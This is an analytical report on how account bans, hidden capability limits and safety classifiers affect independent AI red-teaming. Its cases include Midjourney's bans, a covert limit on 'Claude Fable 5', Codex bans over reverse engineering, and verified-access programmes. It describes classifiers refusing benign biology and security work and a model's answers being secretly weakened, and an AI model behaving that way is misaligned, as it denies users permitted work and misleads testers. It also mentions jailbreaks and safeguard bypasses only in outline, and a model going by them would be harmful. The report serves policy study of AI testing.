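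Southen had to open new accounts to finish the project. Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. The article is unclear on whether he lost three accounts or four, but he told VentureBeat that Midjourney had banned him three times, at a cost "approaching $300". He also said the first ban came within eight hours of his investigation and posts.

Just before Christmas, according to Marcus and Southen, Midjourney added a warning to its terms of service that anyone who used the service "to try to violate" intellectual property rights could face legal action or a permanent ban. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers quote a different sentence as the new one, in which Midjourney threatens to "come find You" and collect money if a user's knowing infringement costs the company anything. Either sentence could worry a tester who types "screencap" to see whether the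 model copies films, because the tester is trying to make the model infringe, though with no wish to pirate the films.

Marcus and Southen believe that Midjourney was trying to suppress their findings. The timing is consistent with that, and the company had a financial reason to want the subject dropped. Disney later sued it over similar images, and the software developer Willison notes that the 110-page complaint consists mostly of examples. But a company enforcing a rule against infringement would also look for posts like Southen's, and Midjourney gave him no explanation that would settle what its motive was.

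The bans didn't stop Southen. Each one cost him roughly $100, and as a film artist he had a strong professional interest in the results. If his case had a chilling effect, it was on people who heard about it and had less reason to persist.

### Boucher's follow-up tests

In January 2024, Tim Boucher, an independent researcher in Canada, was making images for a book with Midjourney when the prompts "dystopian resort" and "beach party" produced nudity, which the company's rules prohibit. Thalen reports in *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art* that the only contact address Boucher could find was for billing, and that the company directed other questions to a chat server with about 17 million users. Boucher instead wrote about the flaw on Medium and took it to The Debrief, a news site.

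The Debrief reproduced the problem and ran its article on 1 February. Boucher lost his account less than 24 hours later. The Debrief's follow-up, *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform*, reports that Midjourney gave no reason and had not yet answered his requests for a refund, his old images and the data it held on him. Thalen's outlet, the Daily Dot, tried the prompt "beach party photos" after the ban and still got nudity.

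Boucher writes that the article "presumably" caused the ban. That seems likely, because his own post had been online for about two weeks without consequence. Southen's first ban also came soon after he posted his results. In both cases, the company may have acted mainly because of the publicity rather than its automated checks on prompts. Testers who conclude this might keep testing but stop publishing their results.

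Later in 2024, Boucher wrote in *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, a statement for the US Copyright Office, that he had given up on checking whether Midjourney had fixed the flaw because he would have needed a second account. By then he had learned of section 1201, the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks, and feared that getting around his suspension would violate it. He was also "extremely reluctant" to run similar tests on other companies' systems. He wrote that he wouldn't have published his findings if he had known of the legal risk earlier.

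This is the clearest account of deterrence from the period, because Boucher identifies the test he abandoned and explains why. His fear was probably mistaken, since the Copyright Office concluded that October that opening a new account after a ban probably doesn't violate section 1201. But it still had a chilling effect, because people act on the risk they perceive. He also wrote that he could not appeal, but Longpre and colleagues found evidence that Midjourney had an appeals process, which he may not have known about.

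Boucher wrote the statement with the Hacking Policy Council, which was campaigning for an exemption from section 1201, so he had a reason to stress that law over the loss of his account. He expected the Council to file the statement. However, the August 2024 letter from the Council and Joint Academic Researchers uses Southen's bans to illustrate the harm to individuals and doesn't mention Boucher, although Southen had carried on and Boucher had stopped.

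### What researchers told Longpre and colleagues

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues proposed legal and technical safe harbours. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and the chatbot company Inflection had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity and gave no total, so there may have been a few cases or dozens.

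Some researchers reportedly waited for someone else to go first and then copied that person's approach. Their studies therefore started later or covered less than they could have. If many people behave this way, suspending one researcher's account could hold back several others whose accounts were never closed. This is the kind of conformity Penney describes.

Other researchers shared their results only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce and delayed public warnings. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to a lack of guidance on what to publish. Fear of suspension could also contribute, but a researcher might keep a jailbreak private because criminals could use it. In a talk that October, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said, however, that academics want to post their findings on Twitter before someone else does.

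When a researcher switches to a safer topic or a milder attack, the resulting paper may look normal, and only the researcher knows which test it replaced.

Fear of being banned may have led testers to Meta's downloadable Llama models, but Longpre and colleagues give another reason for the models' popularity. Rigorous testing often requires access to a model's internal probabilities and a version that won't change during the study, and commercial services rarely offer either. Someone who chose Llama 2 for those reasons would have chosen it even if no company had ever banned a tester. Still, researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they would rather test deployed systems with millions of users.

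OpenAI's models were the other popular target. Longpre and colleagues write that many researchers were tentative about testing them, although OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax". That caution makes sense if OpenAI rarely punished testers but never told them when it would, because someone who had tried a hundred jailbreaks without trouble still couldn't be sure about the next one. But the models' popularity with testers in early 2024 is also evidence against a general collapse of outside testing.

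In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), a transcript from that April, Longpre recalls that he and others at MIT were considering projects to test OpenAI's systems. They read the terms and emailed the company, which never replied. They remained worried about legal liability, including what might happen if they opened a second account after a suspension. Steven Englund, a lawyer for entertainment industry groups, understood Longpre to mean that they had abandoned a project, but Longpre hadn't said so.

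Morgan Reed, who leads a trade association for app developers, thought better communication could solve such problems and said Longpre could have emailed him. Longpre answered that thousands of researchers couldn't all get permission from companies that might have one or two people reading their messages. Reed's offer would probably have helped Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, but been less useful to someone who had never heard of Reed.

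Longpre said in his talk that researchers with fewer connections were often afraid of losing their accounts, and perhaps their chances of a job at the same companies. A promise to restore wrongly closed accounts would address the fear of losing an account but not the fear about jobs.

### Who is missing and who speaks up

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is skewed because it comes from people who chose to do safety research. It leaves out those who decided against it, those without access to the models and those who were too worried about legal liability. The last group could be the most strongly deterred. A student who reads the terms of service and picks another thesis topic has no suspended account to report and probably doesn't know any of the authors.

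Testimony from advocates can also exaggerate the problem. Longpre and colleagues argued for protections that would benefit them and the peers they consulted. People who have lost an account are more likely to come forward than those who tested without trouble. Some may blame a company's rules for a project that would have failed anyway for lack of time or money.

One artist's case can also be mistaken for four if each source is counted as separate evidence. Southen wrote about his bans with Marcus, discussed them with VentureBeat, and co-wrote the safe harbour paper with 22 others. He is also evidently the unnamed researcher in the August letter to the Copyright Office.

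More than 350 researchers and other professionals signed an open letter saying that independent researchers feared legal reprisals. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers told the Copyright Office that the number of signatures showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The signatures do show that many people in the field wanted better protection, but people could have signed out of sympathy without ever having changed their own testing.

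Suppose 100 people want to test a model. Fear keeps 10 from starting and makes another 20 tone down their work, so 30% are affected. If all 20 who toned down their work sign an open letter, but only 10 of the 70 unaffected testers do, two-thirds of the signatories would be people who were affected, more than twice the true share. The letter would still include none of the people who never started.

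To find people who gave up testing, a survey has to begin with a wider group than active testers. Social media research offers a precedent. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them. Such a survey reaches people who gave up, but it can't show what share of all researchers stopped unless it also counts those who continued.

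### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No survey published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a broad sample of AI red-teamers, including people who gave up, whether the risk of suspension changed their work. The closest studies use interviews about the job itself. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 red-teamers from companies and universities about their daily work and the organisations around them. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) also draws on interviews with practitioners, about the challenges of testing generative AI.

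Companies' terms can still leave researchers unsure whether their work is allowed. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) finds that these terms differ widely. OpenAI requires approval for national security uses, which could affect academics who study security. Anthropic restricts deceptive techniques, although psychologists often deceive participants in legitimate experiments. A psychologist may reasonably wonder whether the rule applies to her. Whether she changes her experiment depends on how likely she thinks enforcement is.

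Published papers provide some indirect evidence. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined a sample of peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that 36% didn't make usable code openly available. This is consistent with the claim that researchers hold back sensitive findings. But researchers may have withheld code to avoid helping attackers, or because they never tidied it up.

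Overall, AI safety research shows no sign of a collapse. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on attacking or constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. The share might have grown even faster without the risk of suspension. The category covers defences as well as attacks, and the percentages don't show which models researchers tested, so they would not change if a student dropped a jailbreak study of Claude and did the same study on Llama.

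## Claude Fable 5 and hidden limits on AI research

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a restriction that it didn't intend users to notice. The artists and testers whom Midjourney banned at least knew they had been banned, because they could no longer log in.

### The hidden limit and its reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use, but with classifiers that screen requests. On page 13 of the 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic said it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

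Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) copied the original onto his blog. Flagged questions about biology or hacking would go openly to the weaker Opus 4.8, but for frontier development Fable 5 would keep answering and the user would get no notice. Anthropic gave three examples of how it could weaken the answers:

- Prompt modification changes the user's text before the model reads it.
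- Steering vectors push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of its weights, or a few extra ones.

Press accounts disagreed about how the limits worked. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) wrote that the model's answers were deliberately weakened. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that the program would default to a less capable model. Goldman was right, because the original passage ruled out a switch to another model, and the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the first design as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

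Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is a tiny share of all traffic, but not necessarily of the affected organisations' own traffic. If they sent as many requests as the average customer, the limit would have affected roughly 30% of their requests, or about 3% if they sent ten times as many.

Researchers began objecting within hours. On 10 June Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible, and on 11 June it revised the card. Anthropic kept the restriction, but flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and programmers using the API would get a reason for the refusal. Users could have encountered the hidden version for three days at most, because on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone until 1 July.

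### Why a hidden limit spoils a test

Suppose an outside tester wants to know how well Fable 5 can build a training pipeline. This matters for safety, because a model that is good at such work could speed up the development of more dangerous ones. The score depends on three things:

score = (1 − f) × U + f × R

Here U is the model's success rate without the limit, R its success rate with the limit, and f the share of tasks that trigger it. If the tester measures 65%, the model could have a success rate of 65% on all tasks, or a rate of 80% that falls to 50% on half of them. Running the test again wouldn't show which is true, because the same tasks would probably trigger the limit again.

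A visible notice lets testers identify the affected tasks and report them separately. Without one, they might publish a finding that the model is too weak to be dangerous when Anthropic had only weakened it for that test. According to the revised card, early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures, which an outsider would probably have attributed to the model itself.

Nobody seems to have traced a published score to the hidden limit, and it would be hard to find one. But the visible safeguards show how much a restriction can distort a result. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable models in two ways. One method counted an answer from the fallback model (the weaker model that takes over) like any other, and the other counted every such task as a failure. The first two rows of the table come from *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI,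 and the third comes from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which covers the model's September successor.

| Model and test | Fallback answers counted | Fallbacks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5, overall Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1, coding (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 85.02% | 79.03% |

On the science test, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The gap implies that Opus 4.8, standing in for Fable 5, correctly answered about 38% of all the test's questions. The higher score therefore partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance, and the lower one mostly reflects how often the classifiers fired, so neither measures Fable 5's scientific knowledge. The overall index barely moved, so a reader who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

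Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of Fable 5's trials falling back to Opus 4.8. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they lowered the score by about 18 percentage points on the trials they affected. An independent red-teamer with an ordinary account can't make this comparison, even when every switch to the fallback model is visible.

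Testers can also miss a notice that appears outside the model's answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log instead of in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. They reported a pass rate of 22.8% for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for those on which Opus 4.8 took over.

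The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original card, in which Anthropic expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended limit. If that was correct, most red-teamers had little to worry about, since a jailbreak about poisons has nothing to do with chip design. But testers had to take Anthropic's word for it, which independent testing is meant to make unnecessary.

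### Anthropic's reason for hiding it

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic's developer team said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. The team said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that a visible safeguard "needs to cast a wider net" and so flags more requests by mistake.

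The argument makes sense. If a rival lab wants help with its training system and a notice appears whenever the classifier fires, the lab's engineers can reword the request until the notice disappears. To stop them, Anthropic has to block the rewordings too, some of which will look just like a student's homework. Without a notice, the engineers don't know which wording worked.

However, a hidden limit only slows such people down. Engineers can time the code that Fable 5 writes or compare it with another model's code. A large lab can do this hundreds of times, but a doctoral student probably can't. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from improving their AI at America's expense. Those adversaries may find it easier than most academics to discover that their answers are being weakened.

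Anthropic's trade-off is also hard to check because the passage that replaced the original includes no new estimate of the traffic affected. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much more legitimate work the visible version catches. Anthropic did write in the new passage that it prioritized its classifiers' coverage to launch sooner and would work on their precision afterwards.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic didn't openly downgrade AI research requests as it did for biology. He saw the hidden limit as a way to protect the company's lead. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued in an X post quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez that, to slow AI down, the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research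 and let everyone else use it.

The first objection is the strongest, because Anthropic adopted Lambert's alternative within two days. The other two are about whether the company should restrict this work at all, and a notice doesn't resolve them.

Mowshowitz criticised the secrecy but pointed out that every AI company already weakens some answers invisibly, through training. A tester who only wants to know what customers get may not need to know whether training or a later safeguard made an answer worse. But a company can adjust a safeguard at any time without changing the model's name, so even a careful test result might be wrong within days.

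### What wide classifiers cost

The biology and security classifiers, which were visible from the start, give some idea of how much broad classifiers block. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests. The rate was much higher for specialists. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Mowshowitz couldn't get Fable 5 to discuss its own system card, though he had no other trouble with the classifiers.

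Amazon researchers found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and their report led to the export controls. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the technique involved only routine defensive work. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time, and warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

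Anthropic deliberately built a safety margin into its security classifiers, as it did with its biology classifier, and made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A security professional who gets a refusal may therefore have run into a policy rather than a mistake that Anthropic will soon correct.

Biologists still had trouble after the August update, which kept the switches for virology, toxicology and molecular design. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the September model refused both dangerous and benign biology tasks. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started the analysis. The typical interrupted attempt had already run four commands. Late refusals can waste more of a biologist's time than early ones, so LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model.

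*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin again for that model, although false positives were less of a problem than when Fable 5 launched.

### Which design deters more

A hidden limit has no chilling effect while nobody knows about it. Researchers ask the same questions as before, get worse answers and may publish them, which makes a hidden limit the worst design for the accuracy of research.

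That changes once people learn of the limit, because they don't know which answers it affects. In the rule from the start of the report, B > p × C + h, the expected benefit of the test, B, falls even if the account is safe.

Suppose a sound result is worth $300 to a researcher, publishing a wrong one would do $2,000 of damage to her reputation, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that a limit will affect her test. If the limit is visible, she sees the notice and publishes nothing, so her expected benefit is 0.9 × $300, or $270. If it is hidden, she would publish the wrong result, so she also has to subtract 0.1 × $2,000, which leaves $70. If running the test involves $100 worth of hassle, she would run it under the visible limit but not under the hidden one.

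If she skips it because she fears a secretly weakened answer, that is a chilling effect, since the weakened answer works like a penalty. The true chance of getting one might be far below 10%, but she gets no notices that would let her correct her estimate. Mowshowitz saw many people on Twitter confidently claim that the real share of traffic must be much higher than 0.03%.

Mowshowitz also compared hidden and visible limits using hypothetical figures. Out of a million requests, a hidden limit at Anthropic's estimated rate would affect 300, while a visible one that fired ten times as often would affect 3,000. But if people worried about hidden interference in 3% of their requests, they would doubt 30,000 answers, nearly all of them unaffected. He concluded that the visible limit would do less harm.

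That is probably right for a limit that people know about, at least in AI research. The comparison could be different in biology, where a visible classifier blocked nearly everything at first. A virologist might prefer a small chance of a bad answer to an almost certain refusal, unless she planned to rely on the answer in a laboratory. Visible flags can also make users worry about their accounts, while a hidden limit gives them no warning.

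### What researchers did and what they said

Most of the reaction consisted of statements. Lambert called the policy "appalling" and wrote that he couldn't trust the model in his own field. Understanding AI reported fears that the secrecy would hold back academic research. Lambert also described colleagues who felt more motivated to build open models, which could lead to displacement but doesn't show that anyone had moved. None of these accounts identifies a project that someone dropped, shrank or moved to another model because of the hidden limit. The critics also spoke openly, and several attacked Anthropic under their own names.

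Evaluators changed their practices in response to the visible safeguards and a rule about data, rather than the hidden limits. Vals AI published two sets of scores, and Agents' Last Exam separated tasks by which model had completed them. Both teams kept testing but had to do extra work.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because Anthropic requires users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize requires providers to agree to retain no data, because a leak of its private questions would ruin the test. This is a borderline chilling effect, since ARC Prize was protecting its questions and had no reason to fear a ban. It is still the best-documented case in this episode of monitoring that stopped a legitimate test, but the hidden limit played no part in the decision.

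Usage data probably couldn't show how many others held back. The hidden limit didn't last long enough for most research projects to start or stop, and Fable 5 was then unavailable for nearly three weeks. When it returned, it had a visible limit and a stricter security classifier. If AI researchers sent it fewer requests in July than in early June, the reason might be that they had lost trust in Anthropic, run into more refusals or got used to another model in the meantime.

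## The 2026 Codex bans and verified access for security work

In autumn 2026, people began using AI to reverse engineer gadgets they owned, that is, to work out how the products operated without their source code or design documents. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything let coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code do much of this work. In *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, Koebler (2026) describes owners who installed new operating systems on their smart TVs and revived devices that the manufacturers had abandoned. Within weeks, some of these people were getting refusals from Claude or losing their OpenAI accounts.

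### The bans and one reinstatement

The first complaint dates from 12 October, according to VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). A Chinese-speaking user said that OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried the tool with Codex.

The best-known case involves a security researcher who posts on X as log4j. On 23 October, OpenAI closed log4j's account for "cyber abuse", two days after log4j published details of reverse engineering a 2025 Samsung television. That timing comes from *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Log4j put the loss at about $500.

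In a post on X on 26 October, the veteran open-source programmer Eric S. Raymond attacked the AI companies' safety policies. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". Gogineni added that OpenAI didn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. On 2 November, another developer reported a cyber abuse warning after using Codex for a security review of their own code. On 3 November, 11 days after Log4j lost the account, OpenAI restored it and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it.

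Much of this depends on trusting the users. Outsiders can't check log4j's statement that the account did only local reverse engineering and never looked for vulnerabilities. The evidence for the apology is a screenshot that log4j posted. Gogineni's reply is public and makes the story more believable, but it was about the blocks in general. The cases of the users who complained on 12 October and 2 November are weaker because they have no apology to cite.

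An automated mistake seems a more likely cause of log4j's ban than log4j's publicity, because OpenAI reversed the ban and people who hadn't publicised their work reported similar trouble. Log4j also blamed the automated safeguards. Publicity may still have played a part, as Midjourney's bans in 2023 and 2024 also came soon after testers published their results.

OpenAI's written rules seem to allow what log4j describes. They define cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system, including work done without authorisation or with malicious intent. Taking apart one's own television doesn't obviously fit that definition. But the apology didn't mention reverse engineering or any change of policy, as 凤凰网 notes, so the clearest permission for such work is one engineer's post on X.

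OpenAI had wrongly flagged users before. In February 2026, after launching GPT-5.3-Codex, it rerouted some users' requests to an older model because its security checks had flagged them. One user, in *Ask HN* (2026), noticed that Codex had become slower, turned on its logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. In a forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user complained of "false triggers" and quoted OpenAI's plan to start notifying people it had rerouted. A bug, since fixed, reportedly caused some of the flags. As with Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5, users had to find out for themselves. By October, a wrongly flagged user could lose their account, not just temporary access to a better model.

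Gogineni's phrase "difficult decision boundaries" suggests cases where honest and malicious requests look alike, but some complaints concern much easier cases. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, lists six bug reports in which words such as "token", "sync" and "scan" triggered the classifier, and in which one flag affected later, unrelated sessions. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a user says they got the warning after writing ordinary web pages. These complaints are self-selected, so they can't show how common the problem is.

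### Appeals in practice

It isn't clear why OpenAI restored log4j's account. It could have been an appeal, the publicity or a general clean-up after Gogineni promised a fix. OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts it restricted by mistake or how many it has restored. For security work through the API, OpenAI tells users to contact support if they need access back before the seven-day restriction ends. The recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account over candidates' résumés got only a form reply.

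People are more willing to risk a ban if they think an appeal would succeed. In the earlier example, a researcher with $300 to gain and a $5,000 account to lose stops once the perceived risk of a ban passes 6%. If half of wrongly banned users get their accounts back after 11 days, and the interruption costs them $500 each, the average cost of a ban falls to $2,750 and the threshold rises to about 11%. But if the researcher thinks OpenAI restored log4j's account only because people on X were angry, and has no followers of their own, the threshold stays at 6%.

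News of the reinstatement also seems to have spread less widely than news of the ban. On 10 November, a week after log4j got the account back, VPNLab reported that OpenAI hadn't said whether banned users would regain theirs. Someone who read only that article would have overestimated the harm a mistaken ban does.

### What happened to Claude users

Anthropic responded more mildly to the same activity. It usually just sends a flagged security request to Opus 4.8, and according to Cornelißen, the Claude Code session then stays on that older model until the user switches back. The Fable 5.2 announcement lists vulnerability analysis of compiled programs among the affected tasks. Such analysis overlaps heavily with reverse engineering.

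Some users describe refusals and interrupted tasks, which are harsher than a change of model. Koebler quotes a thread saying "Claude is refusing to decompile anything", and 凤凰网 reports that Claude stopped some tasks halfway. Since September, users have also reported false alarms in Claude Code's public issue tracker. One was studying a network driver for their own 3D printer, and another was studying an old video game. In some cases, Opus 4.8 may have refused after the switch. A separate restriction on cloning games, which Anthropic has acknowledged, could explain other cases.

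All the reports of bans that VPNLab had found by 10 November concerned Codex. A Claude user who asks about firmware, the software built into a device, therefore seems to risk a block, meaning an interrupted session and a weaker answer, but not the loss of the account. People who have heard about the Codex bans could still be deterred if they assume that Anthropic does the same, and Cornelißen found no statement from Anthropic about reverse engineering that would reassure them. Anthropic's usage policy forbids looking for vulnerabilities in other people's systems without permission and leaves room for research on one's own, but a classifier can't tell whether the firmware came from the user's own television or someone else's.

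### Moving to local models

The main evidence of a change in behaviour is that people said they were leaving. Koebler reports that people who use AI for reverse engineering were moving to open-weight models, but he gives no count. Users can download these models and run them on their own computers, where they can't lose an account or run into a company's restrictions.

Matt Brown, a security consultant, is the best individual example of displacement, because he was still doing his research but moving it to other models. He told 404 Media that he was buying hardware to run models himself because the big companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He had already used GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that people can run themselves, to uncover secret Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. He complained about unpredictable blocks and didn't mention fear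 of a ban.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had switched models earlier for a similar reason. After an internal OpenAI model broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to use Claude to investigate. According to 凤凰网, the safeguards treated the attack logs as an attack, and Claude refused many requests. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,000 actions. They also wanted to keep stolen credentials and attack data in-house, so they might have chosen a local model even if Claude had not refused.

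A third supposed casualty, Decomp.wtf, probably doesn't belong on the list. Koebler mentions that the site, which helped people reverse engineer software and games with AI, had shut down. VPNLab points out that its author said the decision followed objections from people who decompile games (that is, rebuild their source code), not pressure from an AI company. A different site, Decomp.dev, closed in October. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, attributes that closure to AI having made the work too easy.

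The autumn's events are good evidence of blocking and fair evidence of displacement. The evidence of deterrence is weak, because nobody in these reports describes dropping a project to protect an account. Such people may well exist. Running a strong model at home takes an expensive computer and some skill. A consultant like Brown can manage it, but someone who only wants to remove ads from their television may give up, and reporters are unlikely to hear about it.

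The people leaving Codex were mostly testing televisions and gas monitors, not Codex itself, so OpenAI loses customers and feedback on false positives more than it loses safety research. Losing a red-teamer who tests Codex would do more damage, because the flaws in Codex would remain for someone else, perhaps a criminal, to find. No AI company can monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, so malicious users who switch to one also go unmonitored.

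A classifier can look better than it is when innocent users leave. Suppose 900 of 1,000 flagged security accounts are innocent. If half of the innocent users leave and the misusers stay, 450 of the remaining 550 flagged accounts are innocent. The share of wrongful flags drops from 90% to 82%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

### How verified access works

Both companies offer security professionals a way around many of these blocks. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber (or Daybreak), has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Individuals can normally apply only for the lowest tier of each.

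| | OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Anthropic Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| Which individuals can apply | Adults with an eligible paid plan, in supported regions | Users with a paid plan, such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters |
| What they must provide | Proof of identity, a physical security key and stricter sign-in settings | Government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, a description of their security work and secure sign-in |
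| Work it is meant for | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking and fixing known flaws | Much the same, plus confirming that a suspected flaw is real |
| Models with fewer blocks | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Published target for a decision | None | Two days |

Anthropic's offer to individuals is better in one important respect, because those it approves can use Mythos, its most capable line of models, with looser safeguards. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, for everyone in Blue. It also groups reverse engineering with penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system with its owner's permission) and doesn't list reverse engineering among the uses for Blue, so it is unclear how much Blue would help someone like log4j.

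The higher tiers are for organisations. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), and gives access to models specialised for security. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Red Team Access allows similar work for up to 75 people in an organisation. An established testing firm needs one strong credential, such as recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A small firm without one must show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with recognised certificates, describes its services publicly and has done recent work. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

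Approved users still face restrictions. OpenAI limits the work to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, and users can't share or resell their access. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious purpose. Its looser safeguards apply only to security, so a verified user's questions about biological viruses still go through the biology classifier. Both companies warn that approved users will still run into some blocks.

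### Approvals and waiting times

Neither company has published how many people apply or what share it approves. Anthropic publishes target review times, which have changed during the year. In July it aimed to decide within two business days, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. An early October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* gave seven. The target is now two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though Anthropic says demand is making Red Team reviews take longer. OpenAI says the identity check may be quick but gives no time for the whole review.

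Two accounts describe Anthropic quickly approving researchers its safeguards had blocked. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security researcher says he was blocked in April after asking Claude Code about settings in Git, a common programming tool, and was approved a few days after applying. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved within three hours.

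These two cases probably make the system look better than it is. Both date from the programme's early months, and people who wait three weeks for a rejection have less reason to post about it. AppSec Santa also suspects that Anthropic favours applicants with public work tied to a named organisation, such as conference talks or security flaws they are credited with finding. If so, a student just starting out would have a worse chance of approval than these two applicants.

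Anthropic admitted in July that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered an appeal form. Rejected applicants can now try again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. At OpenAI, support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also apologised for a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed some individual Blue users' access. Those users had to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining it.

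### Who benefits and who is left out

Proof of identity and a work history make misuse riskier for the applicant and give the company some grounds for trust, though, like a classifier, they don't reveal the applicant's purpose. Penetration testers with an employer and a few certificates may get much better service after an afternoon of paperwork.

A rough calculation shows who could benefit from verification. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly flagged 4,000 of 20,000 security and biology professionals. If all 20,000 worked in security, and verification cut the risk of a wrongful flag from 20% to 5% for 12,000 of them, the total would drop to 2,200, but 1,600 of those flags would fall on the 8,000 people without verification.

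A company might then feel free to block more, since professionals can apply for verified access. If the risk of a wrongful flag rose to 35% for unverified users, the total number of wrongful flags would be 3,400. The company could accurately report fewer wrongful flags than before, even though unverified users would be almost twice as likely as before to get one.

Something like this may already be happening. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Fable 5 as making the model broadly available while blocking security work that could serve attack or defence. Anthropic also promises vetted users wider access in the post. The following month, it broadened the security blocks again for Fable 5.1, though it might have done so anyway because a more capable model is more dangerous if misused.

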